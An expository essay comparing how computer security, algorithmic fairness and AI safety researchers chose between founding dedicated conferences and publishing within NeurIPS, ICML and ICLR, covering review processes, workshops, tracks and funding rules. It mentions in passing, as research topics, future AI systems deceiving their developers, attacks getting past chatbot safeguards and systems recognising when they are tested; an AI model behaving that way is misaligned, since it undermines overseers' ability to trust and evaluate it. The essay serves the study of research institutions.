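# Separate Conferences or Mainstream Ones for New Research Fields: Security, Fairness and AI Safety Compared

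## What conferences do in computer science, and the choices open to a new field

Researchers in a new field have to decide where to publish. In most sciences they choose among journals, but in computer science they choose mainly among conferences, regular meetings where researchers present papers that other researchers have already reviewed and selected. Members of a new field can submit their papers to the conferences of their parent field, the larger discipline they came from, or they can found a dedicated conference with its own reviewers and published volume. There are also several arrangements between these two.

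Researchers in computer security and algorithmic fairness founded their own conferences. Algorithmic fairness is the study of discrimination, accountability and transparency in automated decisions. AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including alignment, which studies how to make systems pursue what people intend. Its researchers have mostly stayed with the three large, general machine learning (ML) conferences: NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

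### Why the name of a conference matters

A German Research Foundation report found no discipline other than computer science where conference papers play a central role, according to *Beyond Journals* (2026), a paper on how Hungary evaluates its computer scientists. In *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road*, the historian Bouma-Sims (2021) counted about 2.5 million conference papers among the 4.9 million records of dblp, the standard computer science bibliography. Even in electrical engineering, a closely related field, conference proceedings took only four of the top 50 places in a 2019 ranking of publications.

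Bouma-Sims, in an undergraduate thesis that draws on archives and interviews with eight professors, attributes the prominence of conferences in computer science to the field's growth. Conferences kept researchers in touch when the field was small, and when journals could no longer keep up with the number of papers, conference proceedings had room for them. By the late 1980s reviewed proceedings reached about as many readers as journals did, and subfields whose best work already appeared at conferences had little reason to move it. He concedes that eight interviews are a thin base. By his account, there is also a long precedent for new fields splitting off. In the 1960s and 1970s computing had grown so much that it had to subdivide, partly to make room for specialised papers and partly to keep any sense of community.

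The custom then became part of the rules for academic careers. In its 1999 memo *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents computing research in North America, argued that universities should stop judging computer scientists by journal papers alone. Its current guidance, *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), goes further. It calls reviewed conferences the discipline's primary venue, equal or preferable to journals, and mentions acceptance rates below 20% as an example of their selectivity. People often read a venue's acceptance rate, the share of submitted papers it takes, as a measure of prestige, as Kim (2018) notes in *Author-Based Analysis of Conference versus Journal Publication in Computer Science*. Departments act on the CRA's guidance.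 Under Swarthmore's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*, for example, the department gives the CRA document to the college's tenure committee to explain how to weigh conference papers. Some evaluators also use published conference rankings, such as CORE and the Chinese CCF list.

Amato and colleagues point out that in some areas of computing a doctorate yields only two or three papers. A student who publishes one of them at a conference in its first year therefore has a third or half of their publication record at a venue that hiring committees don't know and rankings don't list. If the paper appeared at NeurIPS instead, even committee members who couldn't judge the work could recognise the conference.

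### One paper from submission to proceedings

The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes how papers are reviewed for the 2026 NeurIPS conference. Authors submit an anonymised paper of at most nine pages and declare what type of contribution it makes, such as theory or a negative result. Reviewers bid for the submissions they would like to read, and the organisers use the bids to match papers with reviewers. Each reviewer writes an assessment, grades the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives it an overall score from 1 to 6.

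An area chair, a researcher who oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers, then writes a first summary, called a meta-review, to tell the authors what might still change the outcome. The authors answer the reviews in writing but may not revise the paper. After the reviewers and area chair discuss the answers, the area chair and a senior area chair agree whether to propose acceptance or rejection. The senior area chair takes the proposed decisions to the programme chairs, who are at the top of the hierarchy. The reviewers' scores do not bind the area chair, who may overrule even a unanimous set of reviewers but must give a justification as thorough as a full review. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) tells area chairs that their judgement largely determines the programme.

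The NeurIPS main track received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290 (24.52%), according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Once a paper is accepted, its authors prepare a final version for the proceedings, with one extra page, and someone has to present it in person, usually beside a poster. If nobody does, the organisers may withdraw the acceptance.

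This procedure relies on whoever is in the reviewing pool, which matters a good deal to a new field. The programme committee (the researchers who review submissions and decide what gets in) comes from the parent field, and its members bring that field's tastes. The handbook warns area chairs that "Unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't", and asks them to correct for the bias.

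NeurIPS is also archival, meaning that a paper in its proceedings counts as formally published and its authors may not publish it again elsewhere. The handbook also forbids them to send the same work to another archival venue while NeurIPS is reviewing it. A paper can therefore appear in only one archival venue. When a field's members publish a paper at a dedicated conference, the parent field does not review it or include it in its proceedings. If authors could publish in both places, much of the dispute over separate conferences would go away.

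### Four things a conference supplies

A computer science conference does several jobs at once, including certifying that competent people have checked a piece of work and giving that work an audience. Halpern and Parkes (2011), in *Journals for Certification, Conferences for Rapid Dissemination*, treat these two functions as separate and favor returning certification to journals. Their reasons are still persuasive. Journals can work without deadlines or tight page limits, and conference reviewers rarely check proofs as thoroughly as journal reviewers do.

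Third, conferences give researchers a community, including colleagues, collaborators and a sense of belonging. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) lists community as one of the four missions of AI conferences, along with scientific exchange, spreading results and a duty to include people from under-represented groups.

Their list omits a fourth function, which an established field can take for granted. Conferences also define what belongs to a field, through the call for papers and through decisions about whether a good paper contributes to that field or is about something else. ICML, as Chen and colleagues quote it, invites work from all areas of machine learning, but a legal analysis of credit scoring or an argument about how a future system might deceive its developers may not fit even that broad scope. Pham, Klamma and Jarke (2011), in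 *Development of Computer Science Disciplines*, relay a related complaint that the conference system favours safe, incremental papers over directions outside a conference's established core.

A field may need some of these and already have the others. Fifty people scattered over thirty universities need to meet, and a workshop is enough for that. A field whose members cannot get tenure needs certification that outsiders trust, which a young conference lacks. If the parent field's reviewers keep asking for experiments the subject does not need, the field needs its own boundary, and the weaker forms of separation may not be enough.

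### The choices, in order of separation

The table runs from no separation to complete separation. The entries describe the usual case, and individual venues differ.

| Choice | Who controls the reviewers | Who is in the room | What credit the author gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in the main programme | The parent field's programme chairs | The parent field at large | Archival, under a name committees know |
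| Workshop | The workshop's organisers | Specialists, plus curious attendees of the host conference | Slight; usually non-archival |
| Track | The host conference, often with separate reviewers or criteria | The same crowd as for the rest of the main programme | Archival, under the host's name |
| Co-located meeting | The meeting's own organisers | Specialists, plus visitors from next door | Depends on whether it has proceedings |
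| Journal | The editors | Nobody, unless a conference offers a slot | Archival, and legible to other disciplines |
| Dedicated conference | The new field | Mostly the new field | Archival, under a name that has yet to earn its standing |

A conference's main programme consists of its fully reviewed papers. A workshop is a small themed meeting attached to the conference, usually with lighter review and no formal proceedings. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops as a place for unfinished work and for forming communities. The organisers recruit their own programme committee, so a new field can choose its own reviewers for the workshop. All NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, so authors can later submit the same work to a main programme.

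The arrangement has two weaknesses. The first is that organisers have to apply again each year, and Zamzmi and colleagues say that belonging to an existing series neither helps nor hinders a proposal. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Workshops* (NeurIPS, 2026) reports 454 valid proposals and 102 acceptances, which is about as selective as the main track. A field that meets only in workshops therefore can't be sure of a place the following year. ICML (2026) likewise asks outside researchers to propose and chair its workshops. The second weakness is that NeurIPS does not want finished work in workshops, and papers from the main conference should not reappear there. As a result, the field's drafts are presented together, while its best results are scattered among several thousand posters at the main conference.

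Credit for workshop papers depends on who is reading. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026) separately reports 94 main-conference papers and 16 workshop papers at NeurIPS 2026. Both papers covered in The Korea Times' *LG Uplus advances smartphone AI with breakthrough papers at top global conference* (2026) are workshop papers. A machine learning hiring committee will very likely notice the difference, though a newspaper reader will not.

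A track is a part of the main programme with its own call for papers, and often its own reviewers or criteria. NeurIPS has one for evaluations and datasets, which follows the same timeline and overall process as the main track but gives reviewers separate instructions (NeurIPS, 2026). A track is probably the easiest way to change what counts as a good paper while keeping the host conference's audience and reputation. But the host's organisers decide whether the track exists and who runs it.

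With a co-located meeting, the new field makes that decision. Such a meeting is an independent event held at the same place and about the same time as a larger conference, so people can attend both on one trip. The term is also used more loosely. In its October newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) applies it to "affinity events" for particular communities, though NeurIPS issues the call for those itself. NeurIPS also connects the Sydney conference with AJCAI and ACML, two independent regional conferences, in the same newsletter.

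A journal reviews papers separately from any meeting. Its editors choose the reviewers, and authors can revise and resubmit without waiting a year. Starting one need not be expensive, since Halpern and Parkes cite two respected computer science journals that members of the community started without a publisher. A journal doesn't bring researchers together in person, but conferences have begun to let authors present papers that journals have already accepted. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Journal Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) lists 88 such papers from three journals. According to Halpern and Parkes, database researchers went further years ago and made submission to a journal the only way into one of their leading conferences.

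Journals have another advantage for a field that spans disciplines, because they hold most of the prestige outside computer science. Some of them refuse work that has already appeared at a conference. Halpern and Parkes report that computational biologists could not publish their conference papers in leading biology journals. Some interdisciplinary conferences avoid this problem by reviewing the full paper but printing only a one-page abstract. Any field trying to attract lawyers or economists will face the same problem.

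The last option is a dedicated conference, where the new field controls the call for papers, the reviewers and the proceedings but must also supply the money and volunteers. Halpern and Parkes cite a warning from the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who thought computing had already split into so many conferences that they no longer brought their communities together.

A field's control over reviewing does not increase with every step on this scale. A track is further along than a workshop because it is a lasting institution and gives archival credit, but a workshop gives the field more say over reviewers. A field can also combine steps. Its members can run a workshop, publish in the main programme and edit a journal in the same year, as long as no paper goes to two archival venues.

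Computer security has had dedicated conferences since 1980. Fairness research followed in 2018, though many of its authors continued to publish in the main ML conferences. AI safety has moved the least toward separate conferences. Its papers appear in the main programmes and in a changing set of workshops, including one on the safety and security of AI agents at NeurIPS 2026.

Whether a field should move along the scale depends on four questions. Who reviews new work better, specialists or the wider field? Do members of a field that meets separately end up mostly citing and working with one another? Which arrangement brings in more researchers, especially students who still need a job? And which does more to change what the parent field works on?

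## The case for a separate conference, from security and fairness

The main argument for founding a dedicated conference is that it gives a new field both specialist reviewers and full publication credit, while workshops and main programmes each offer only one of these.

Security and fairness researchers established their own conferences in different ways, and people now give some reasons for separation that the founders did not give at the time.

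### Security: a meeting the parent field wanted

Computer security already had money and founding texts when its researchers began to hold an annual symposium. *Reflections on the 30th Anniversary of the IEEE Symposium*, a history that Neumann, Bishop and two other participants wrote for the 2010 meeting, credits a 1972 report by Jim Anderson for the US Air Force with a large part in establishing the field. According to the same history, nearly all the research money before 1980 came from a few American government offices, most of them military, including the National Security Agency (NSA).

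The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy grew out of a committee of the IEEE Computer Society. George Davida, who helped to organise the first meeting, described its origins in emails of October 2007, which make up the IEEE Security and Privacy Technical Committee's *History*. He recalled that the society's governing board approved the committee in 1979, and that the idea may go back to late 1978. He and Rein Turn then moved quickly to set up a conference because they saw a need for one. Approval and funding came quickly, since the society was "eager to delve into the area". Security researchers therefore did not have to break away to hold a separate conference, because their parent field's professional society backed it.

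The sources disagree about who the founders were. Davida names himself and Turn. Neumann and colleagues name Davida and Stan Ames, who they say organised the 1980 symposium "more or less by the seat of their pants", and mention Turn only as one of the five organisers of the second symposium. The disagreement may come partly from the question Davida was answering, because the committee's incoming chair had asked him who founded the committee, not who ran the first symposium. But Davida also says that he and Turn organised the conference, and warns that his memory is getting hazy.

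The first symposium took place in April 1980. The anniversary history lists 46 names, while a later retrospective by Neumann, Peisert and Schaefer (2014) puts the attendance at 50. Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle, who had invented public-key cryptography a few years earlier, attended. According to the retrospective, the meeting was closer to an old-style workshop, with invited papers and panels, and calls for papers came later. The organisers handed out preliminary proceedings in 1982 and 1983. From 1984 the IEEE Computer Society produced regular proceedings in time for the meeting, and the symposium's organisation and reviewing began to take their later shape. So for about four years the symposium had hardly any of the formal processes that now give it its prestige.

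The early participants did get an audience that took their problems seriously. In 1983 Virgil Gligor gave a paper on denial-of-service attacks, which stop legitimate users from using a system. Neumann and colleagues write that it raised concerns most people had ignored until then. The symposium also made allowances that a general conference would have had little reason to make. Clark Weissman spoke in 1988 about Blacker, a device for controlling encryption, but his paper appeared in the proceedings only in 1992 because he could not get it cleared for publication sooner.

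Security researchers also have to decide whether to announce the exploitable flaws they find in real systems. The question came up repeatedly at the symposium, and Neumann and colleagues report that its community usually favors openness. Members of a field who meet only in scattered sessions of a larger conference have less chance to work out a shared position on such questions.

Davida had a personal reason to care about who controls publication. He recalls that the NSA moved to impose secrecy orders on him and one other person. A committee of the American Council on Education then recommended that cryptographers submit their papers to a "voluntary preview", and he cast the only dissenting vote. He does not say that this led him to found the symposium, but researchers under such pressure had more use than most for a publishing outlet that they ran themselves.

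The organisers moved the symposium to San Francisco in 2012 because the crowd exceeded the fire limits of their old hotel. By 2013 more than 450 people attended. Researchers now count the symposium as one of a "big four", together with the USENIX Security Symposium, the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) and the Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS). CCS belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the other main professional society in computing.

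The 2014 article adds that the symposium has unusual influence with tenure committees. It calls the reason an open question and offers several guesses, including the breadth of the programme, the tie to a major professional society, the willingness of leading researchers to volunteer, and the symposium's age. A new conference can copy some of these, but not the age.

### Fairness: from a workshop to FAccT

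Fairness researchers started inside a machine learning conference. On 12 December 2014, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas ran a one-day workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (FAT/ML), at NIPS (now NeurIPS) in Montreal. They promised to address "growing anxieties" about the use of machine learning in areas such as employment, healthcare and policing.

Cathy O'Neil, who writes the blog mathbabe, sat on the closing panel and described the day in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). Two speakers had created fake Google users who differed only in gender, and found that the "men" got far more ads related to jobs paying over $200,000. Another pair proposed encrypted records that would prove an algorithm had applied the same rules to everyone. A third pair described their work with policy makers and civil rights groups in Washington.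 O'Neil had taken up these questions in 2011, when as far as she knew nobody else was interested. She was delighted to find lawyers, computer scientists and policy people discussing them together.

The workshop was succeeding, and other workshops appeared on recommender systems, on language processing and on the transparency of data and algorithms. In February 2018 the organisers held a separate conference, which they called FAT*. *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* (Benthall, 2018) explains the asterisk as a wildcard, the character that stands for any text in a computer search. It signalled that the conference covered more than the workshops, each of which dealt with one technical area. The organisers renamed the conference FAccT in January 2020.

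They do not seem to have explained plainly why a workshop was no longer enough. The closest thing to an explanation is in a 2018 biography, the World Science Festival's *Solon Barocas*, which says that he helped to launch a stand-alone conference to tackle these issues "across computer science". danah boyd, who co-chaired the track for law, policy and social science, told internet researchers only that a new conference was emerging "after multiple years as a workshop".

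In its first call for papers, from 2017, FAccT divided submissions into six topics, from theory and security to law, policy and social science, so that "a knowledgable and appropriate set of reviewers" would read each paper. Each topic had several chairs. Authors chose one or more topics when they registered a paper, and this determined which members of the programme committee could review it.

Authors also chose whether an accepted paper would appear in full in the proceedings or only as an abstract. Publishing only the abstract left them free to submit the paper to a journal in their own discipline, and boyd called this option "key" for anyone who wanted to do so. Reviewers did not know which option an author had chosen and judged all papers by the same standard. The organisers also welcomed work that authors had already presented at workshops, either unchanged or expanded.

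These rules dealt with problems that a workshop doesn't solve. FAT/ML's organisers could already choose their own reviewers, so expert reviewing alone was no reason to leave. But computer scientists still got little credit for workshop papers, and lawyers who wanted to take part had to travel to a machine learning conference. The new conference gave computer scientists a formal publication and let lawyers take part without going to a machine learning conference. It did not disadvantage either group in their own discipline.

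In its January 2018 press release, FAccT announced 17 papers and 6 tutorials and expected more than 450 people. According to Ekstrand's *CFP*, the call for papers for the following year, the conference sold out with 450 attendees and had accepted 25% of submissions. At that rate, the 17 papers came from about 70 submissions. There were more than six attendees per submission, so people apparently wanted a meeting at least as much as a place to publish.

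### Making room for other methods

The first conference met at New York University's law school, and many of the committee chairs were law professors. Benthall thought that at its best it "didn't look much like a computer science conference at all". One best paper award went to a mathematical study of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and the other to a case study of an algorithm that helps child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, assess risk. Sorelle Friedler, who co-chaired the programme committee, cited the case study's mix of statistics and social context as an example of what the conference hoped to encourage.

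Benthall was less happy with the rest of the programme. Many authors had kept the habits of machine learning even though the organisers had left its conferences, and he saw a strong tendency to turn ethical questions into mathematics. He also noticed that few papers criticised the large technology companies directly, and that many instead examined software used by city governments.

The 2019 conference had a track for law, policy and "Humanistic/Critical Analysis", but the social sciences and humanities did not get their own track until 2020. *Look out for the FAT\*2020 CfP*, written by a member of the new track's committee, describes the conference up to then as mainly one of computer science and law. It presents the new track as a response to scholars who thought that fairness needed "more than just a computational tweak".

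The 2020 conference also introduced CRAFT (Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency), a programme of sessions for criticising the field in formats other than the research paper. CRAFT's organisers selected 13 sessions and invited three more, including one on policing and minority groups in Europe. They also added a "rump session" of five-minute talks that anyone at the conference could sign up to give. *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (2020), written by an attendee, traces the idea to a 2018 NeurIPS workshop, so fairness researchers were still borrowing from the parent field's workshops after they had left for a separate conference.

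This history supports separation because once enough fairness researchers wanted a track for sociologists, their own committee could create one. At NeurIPS, they would have needed the agreement of organisers who answer to all of machine learning. But having their own conference did not by itself free fairness researchers from the parent field's preferences.

### Control of the agenda and the money

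In January 2019, about a year after the first meeting, the organisers agreed a strategic plan with eight goals. The first goal in FAccT (2019) was to be a top-tier publication venue. The second was to be a "home" to computer scientists and people from the many other disciplines the research needs, and the fifth was to remain an independent conference "not beholden to anyone". The last was to "avoid being an island", so the organisers were already worried about isolation.

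The plan also excludes work that doesn't engage deeply with the social side of a problem, and work on purely hypothetical problems rather than ones that are realistic in the near term. Fairness researchers gained the power to decide what counted as part of their field, and they used it to exclude some related work. Someone with a paper on how a future AI system might deceive its developers would be no better off here than at a general machine learning conference.

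The conference became affiliated with ACM in 2019. ACM publishes the proceedings, which first appeared in a machine learning series, but an executive committee of seven to nine people makes the decisions. Under the by-laws that FAccT (2020) ratified and has since amended, the conference accepts only unrestricted money. It acknowledges sponsors but gives them no reserved place in the programme or say over it. Organisers aim to keep each sponsor's share below 20% of the total, and they are supposed to publish what each sponsor gave. The conference does not endorse outside recruiting events, sponsored dinners or parties. Nobody can join the executive committee if a current member has the same employer, and at most one member may come from a company.

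Several of the strictest rules are recent. The founders funded the first conference partly with grants from Google and Facebook Research, companies whose products its authors studied, and partly with foundation money. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) surveyed affiliates and found concern about outsized ties to industry as well as about peer review. The steering committee added the 20% limit, the rule on company employees and the published accounts in October 2023, so the members built up their control over money across five years.

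They now govern a much larger event. In 2019, a committee of 122 chose 41 papers, according to Biometric Update. The later figures below come from the organisers' accounts of reviewing in FAccT (2025) and FAccT (2026).

| Year | Full papers submitted | Papers accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 70 (from the rate) | 17 | 25% |
| 2024 | 725 | about 175 (from the rate) | 24.1% |
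| 2025 | 812 | 218 | 26.8% |
| 2026 | 985 | 325 | 33% |

The organisers attribute the rise in accepted papers in 2026 to the quality of submissions and to a procedure that lets authors revise a paper and have it reviewed again. A committee of 46 chose the first programme, but the conference has grown so much that in 2026 it needed 640 reviewers and 126 area chairs. The year before, it had nearly 700 reviewers, even though 2026 had 21% more papers. Fairness researchers have to find these volunteers every year, and many of them presumably also review for other conferences.

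### Which reasons the founders gave

People usually defend dedicated conferences with five arguments: expert reviewers, room for methods the parent field does not accept, full publication credit, control of the agenda and money, and a shared identity. The table gives the earliest evidence for each argument in security and fairness.

| Argument | Security | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who know the problem | No founder's statement; the first papers were invited | Founders, in the 2017 call for papers |
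| Methods the parent does not accept | No sign of it; the parent society welcomed the subject | Founders invited other disciplines in 2017; a complaint about narrow methods shaped the 2020 tracks |
| Full publication credit | Historians, in 2014 | Founders offered it in 2017 and made it their first goal in 2019 |
| Control of agenda and money | No founder's statement | Organisers, in 2019, with detailed rules from 2020 to 2023 |
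| Shared identity | Historians, describing the 1980 meeting decades later | Founders, in January 2018 |

The table makes the fairness founders look more deliberate than the security founders, partly because they worked when more discussion was recorded online. Davida's few emails are a poor record of what he and his colleagues wanted in 1979, and they may have talked a great deal about reviewers and credit. But they opened with invited papers and had no regular proceedings until 1984, so neither reviewers nor credit can have been their most urgent concern. Anyone who cites the symposium's standing with tenure committees as a reason to found a new conference is citing a result that took decades and that the symposium's own historians can't fully explain.

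The founders of the fairness conference did not complain in any of their documents that machine learning conferences were rejecting fairness papers for using the wrong methods. This popular argument for a separate conference therefore has weaker support than people might assume, even for fairness. The organisers wrote about whom they wanted to bring in. Scholars from other disciplines first pushed openly for a wider idea of what counts as research at the fairness conference itself.

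The evidence on shared identity is more awkward for the case. In the 2018 press release Barocas said that "we've been able to establish a vibrant and diverse community" in a few years. He said this before the conference had met, so the workshops must have built the community. (The same press release has FAT/ML running for over four years, when its first workshop was a little over three years old, so even statements from the time need some checking.)

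The conference seems to have brought the field recognition from outside. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, published in October 2018, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) described fairness as a niche topic that had become "a major subfield of machine learning, complete with a dedicated archival conference". They took the conference as a sign that the field was established. They still counted fairness as part of machine learning, though the law professors on the conference's committees probably did not.

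The best-supported reason for a separate conference is that it combines expert review with formal credit. The fairness founders included both in their first call, and a workshop could not offer the combination. Control of the agenda is also a strong reason, but its value became clear only later, when members wanted to change something.

### The conferences nobody remembers

All of this evidence comes from two conferences that lasted, the symposium and FAccT. A sceptic could object that they are the wrong ones to study, because they are well known because they survived, while conferences that attracted thirty papers and then folded leave little record. If most new conferences fail, these two are weak evidence of what would happen to the next one.

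People who attended the symposium wrote its histories, one of them for an anniversary, which makes this problem worse. In their 2010 history, Neumann and colleagues write that anything meaningful in computer security was probably a topic at the symposium at some point. They may be right, but people who stayed in any field would tend to write that about their own meeting.

They do mention one failure of a kind in the 2014 article. They say that the National Computer Security Conference turned into a trade show, as did the RSA Security Conference, and they take this as a warning about what size could do to their own symposium. This is weak evidence, since it comes from part of a sentence by people who ran a different meeting, but it does suggest that a dedicated conference can fail without closing. Attendance may keep growing while researchers stop seeing the conference as a place to publish,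 and its early authors then lose much of the credit they had hoped for.

A research conference that closed would be a better test, but the two histories include none. The closest example is a workshop on electronic voting that had merged with another on trustworthy elections by 2010. Nobody can quantify the risk without counting the dedicated conferences that computer scientists founded in, say, the 1980s and finding out what became of each.

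The objection defeats any promise that a new conference will gain the symposium's standing, because the conference would have to survive to gain it. The argument about reviewers and credit holds up better. Authors at the 2018 fairness conference got expert reviews and a formal publication whether or not the conference was going to last, although the publication is worth less if it doesn't.

The security and fairness conferences also had help that many other conferences may have lacked. Security had a professional society ready to pay and government funders who already supported the research. Fairness had several years of workshops behind it, grants from foundations and companies, and enough interest to sell out its first meeting. These advantages might explain the conferences' survival better than the decision to separate does. A field considering a separate conference should check whether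 it has similar support, and the simplest way is probably to hold several workshops and see whether they fill up.

If a new conference shuts down, it mainly harms students. The professors who started it usually have jobs already, but a student who published there has a paper at a venue that no longer exists and, under the archival rule, can't move it to a better-known one. FAccT's abstract-only option limits this risk by letting authors publish the full paper elsewhere.

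## The case for staying inside the main machine learning conferences

Fairness researchers founded a conference that offered both expert reviews and formal credit. AI safety researchers who want to stay with the main ML conferences usually worry more about who reads their papers than about reviews or credit. The people who build AI systems already go to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR and might never read the proceedings of a small safety conference.

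### Reaching the people who build AI systems

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued for working within machine learning in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts from 2022. They predicted that experiments with the most advanced systems would become so expensive that very few people would decide what research to do on them. Nobody knew who these people would be, but many could come from the leading machine learning researchers of 2022, most of whom had little sympathy for safety. The safety field therefore had to win some of those researchers over or train safety-minded students who would join them.

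A good technical paper at NeurIPS gives leading researchers a problem to work on and shows that its author knows the field. Many of these researchers care more about an interesting problem than about pay, so high salaries probably won't draw them into AI safety. They also tend to dismiss warnings from people who have contributed little to machine learning.

Another argument for staying is that machine learning discards its methods quickly. Someone who worked on AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique that people still use, because deep learning replaced most of the older methods. Datasets and researchers remain useful for longer. If more researchers had taken up safety in 2009, there would have been more professors to supervise students in it in 2022. A young field might therefore gain most by recruiting in the places where future machine learning professors train.

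The case for staying assumes that conferences still matter to the companies that build the strongest systems. Some language model researchers doubt it. They say they attend mainly to meet people, and that published work lags behind the companies' internal work. But company researchers still publish. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 count of papers at the three conferences since 2019, found Google DeepMind researchers on 107 safety papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51.

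Safety researchers can also learn from the rest of machine learning, where useful results often aren't labeled as safety work. A poster session may have 600 papers. Reading the titles can narrow these to about 60, and reading the abstracts can narrow them to about 15, few enough to visit each poster and ask the authors what went wrong during the work. Regular attendees also notice machine learning researchers rediscovering ideas that safety researchers had posted on their own forums years before, and almost never citing them. This is only an impression, but it's what one would expect if the two groups published in different places.

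### What acceptance proves

Reviewers at the main ML conferences mostly have no stake in AI safety, so their approval should persuade a sceptic more than approval from other safety researchers. Supporters also hope that the conferences' standards will improve the work. Machine learning researchers tend to make progress by reducing a large goal to a small problem with a score that anyone can compute and compare. Authors who expect a hostile stranger to read their paper run more checks before submitting it, even if reviewers' decisions are inconsistent. Researchers in their first few years need outside criticism most, since colleagues seldom tell them bluntly what is wrong with a paper.

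I would expect the benefit to be uneven across the field.

It is easy to score whether an attack gets past a chatbot's safeguards, but much harder to score an argument that a future system would hide its intentions. Researchers who need their papers accepted therefore have a reason to choose problems that are easier to score.

Acceptance also proves less to a sceptic than supporters hope, because reviewers can approve a technical result without believing the author's reasons for wanting it. Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) for academic readers. The *Pragmatic AI Safety* series later explained that the paper did not fully discuss existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) because many academics would not have welcomed that discussion. A reader could therefore start working on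 one of the paper's problems without being persuaded of the danger that motivated it.

It may not matter why people work on AI safety, as long as the research gets done, but those who aren't motivated by existential risk may drift toward versions of a problem that are easier to publish and less relevant to that risk. Supporters of integration accept this possibility, and want researchers who care about existential risk to stay involved and keep the work focused on it.

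### Who would read a separate venue

*Academic AI Safety Journal*, an online discussion of whether to fund a journal for the field, includes a blunt version of the argument that a separate venue would lose outside readers. The proposal lists several benefits, including higher status, better review with less groupthink, and more freedom for academics to work on safety without disguising it as something else. It also lists the risk of "putting safety into an isolated ghetto", when the best conferences already publish a lot of safety work. One participant found that objection decisive, and added that a journal would take a long time to build status and would not deliver better peer review.

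The history of the security symposium supports the remark about status. The claim about readers is harder to judge because nobody in the discussion offers evidence that outsiders read the safety papers at NeurIPS, where each one competes with thousands of other posters. A computer vision researcher could come across a safety paper there, but sharing a conference doesn't make that likely.

Another participant suggested a safety conference without official proceedings, so that authors could present the same paper there and at NeurIPS. If that works, losing outside readers is a reason to avoid separate proceedings but only a weak reason to avoid separate meetings.

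### Workshops and socials since 2016

Safety researchers were organising workshops at the main ML conferences well before chatbots made the subject popular. *ICML Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* (Steinhardt, 2016) invited papers for a meeting in New York on 23 June 2016. Steinhardt asked how anyone can be confident that a system that has performed well will keep doing so when its inputs change, perhaps because someone is trying to fool it. His examples were self-driving vehicles and automated assistants for surgeons.

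The workshop ran again at NIPS later that year, with 29 papers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge was one of its sponsors. CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* explains that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field" and give authors somewhere to publish. The official abstract, NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, presents the subject as reliability engineering, though it also asks how to build autonomous systems safely once people can no longer monitor them. The workshop returned to ICML in 2017. ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* lists robustness and a system's awareness that conditions have changed and ability to adapt.

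By 2022 organisers were more direct. The ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS that year was, as far as its organisers knew, the first at a leading machine learning conference to emphasise existential risk and discuss it openly. Submissions could deal with robustness, monitoring, alignment, or "systemic safety", which includes using machine learning to defend computer networks. The organisers offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who explained how their work related to existential risk and engaged with the existing arguments about it. Offering money for these explanations suggests that the organisers didn't expect many authors to write about existential risk without a financial incentive.

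Safety researchers also hold socials, informal gatherings that appear on the conference programme. Tamirisa and Bharathi's *ML Safety Social* announced one for ICLR in April 2025, with a half-hour panel followed by drinks. The organisers expected at least 150 people and said similar events at the three conferences in 2023 and 2024 drew 150 to 300. These figures are their own, and attending a social takes less commitment than attending a conference. But even the smallest of these gatherings was larger than the first security symposium, so AI safety probably has enough people for a dedicated conference if researchers want one.

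### An alignment track at AAAI

Workshop papers earn little credit, a problem that a track inside a conference can address. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs a large general AI conference outside the main three, announced a special track on AI alignment for its early 2025 meeting and has kept it since.

In its call for the 2026 meeting, AAAI (2025) said it wanted to present alignment problems as research questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". Reviewers for the alignment track judge submissions on relevance to alignment, engagement with earlier alignment research, novelty and quality of evaluation. Judging engagement with earlier research could help with the complaint about rediscovered ideas, because reviewers can mark down papers that ignore previous work. Authors must choose between this track and the main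 one, and AAAI does not transfer papers between them.

AAAI's (2026) call for the 2027 meeting in Montreal adds a criterion for measurements, datasets and tools that other researchers can build on. It also adds topics, including how to oversee AI systems that do AI research and how test results are affected when a system recognises the test. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the organisers of the 2016 NIPS workshop, has co-chaired the track for both years, so safety specialists can evidently get real control over reviewing without leaving a general conference.

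The track is growing but remains small. Its proceedings grew from 586 pages in 2025 (AAAI, 2025) to more than 960 in 2026. The 2026 volume contains 106 papers, while reviewers handled roughly 23,000 submissions to the main track (AAAI, 2026).

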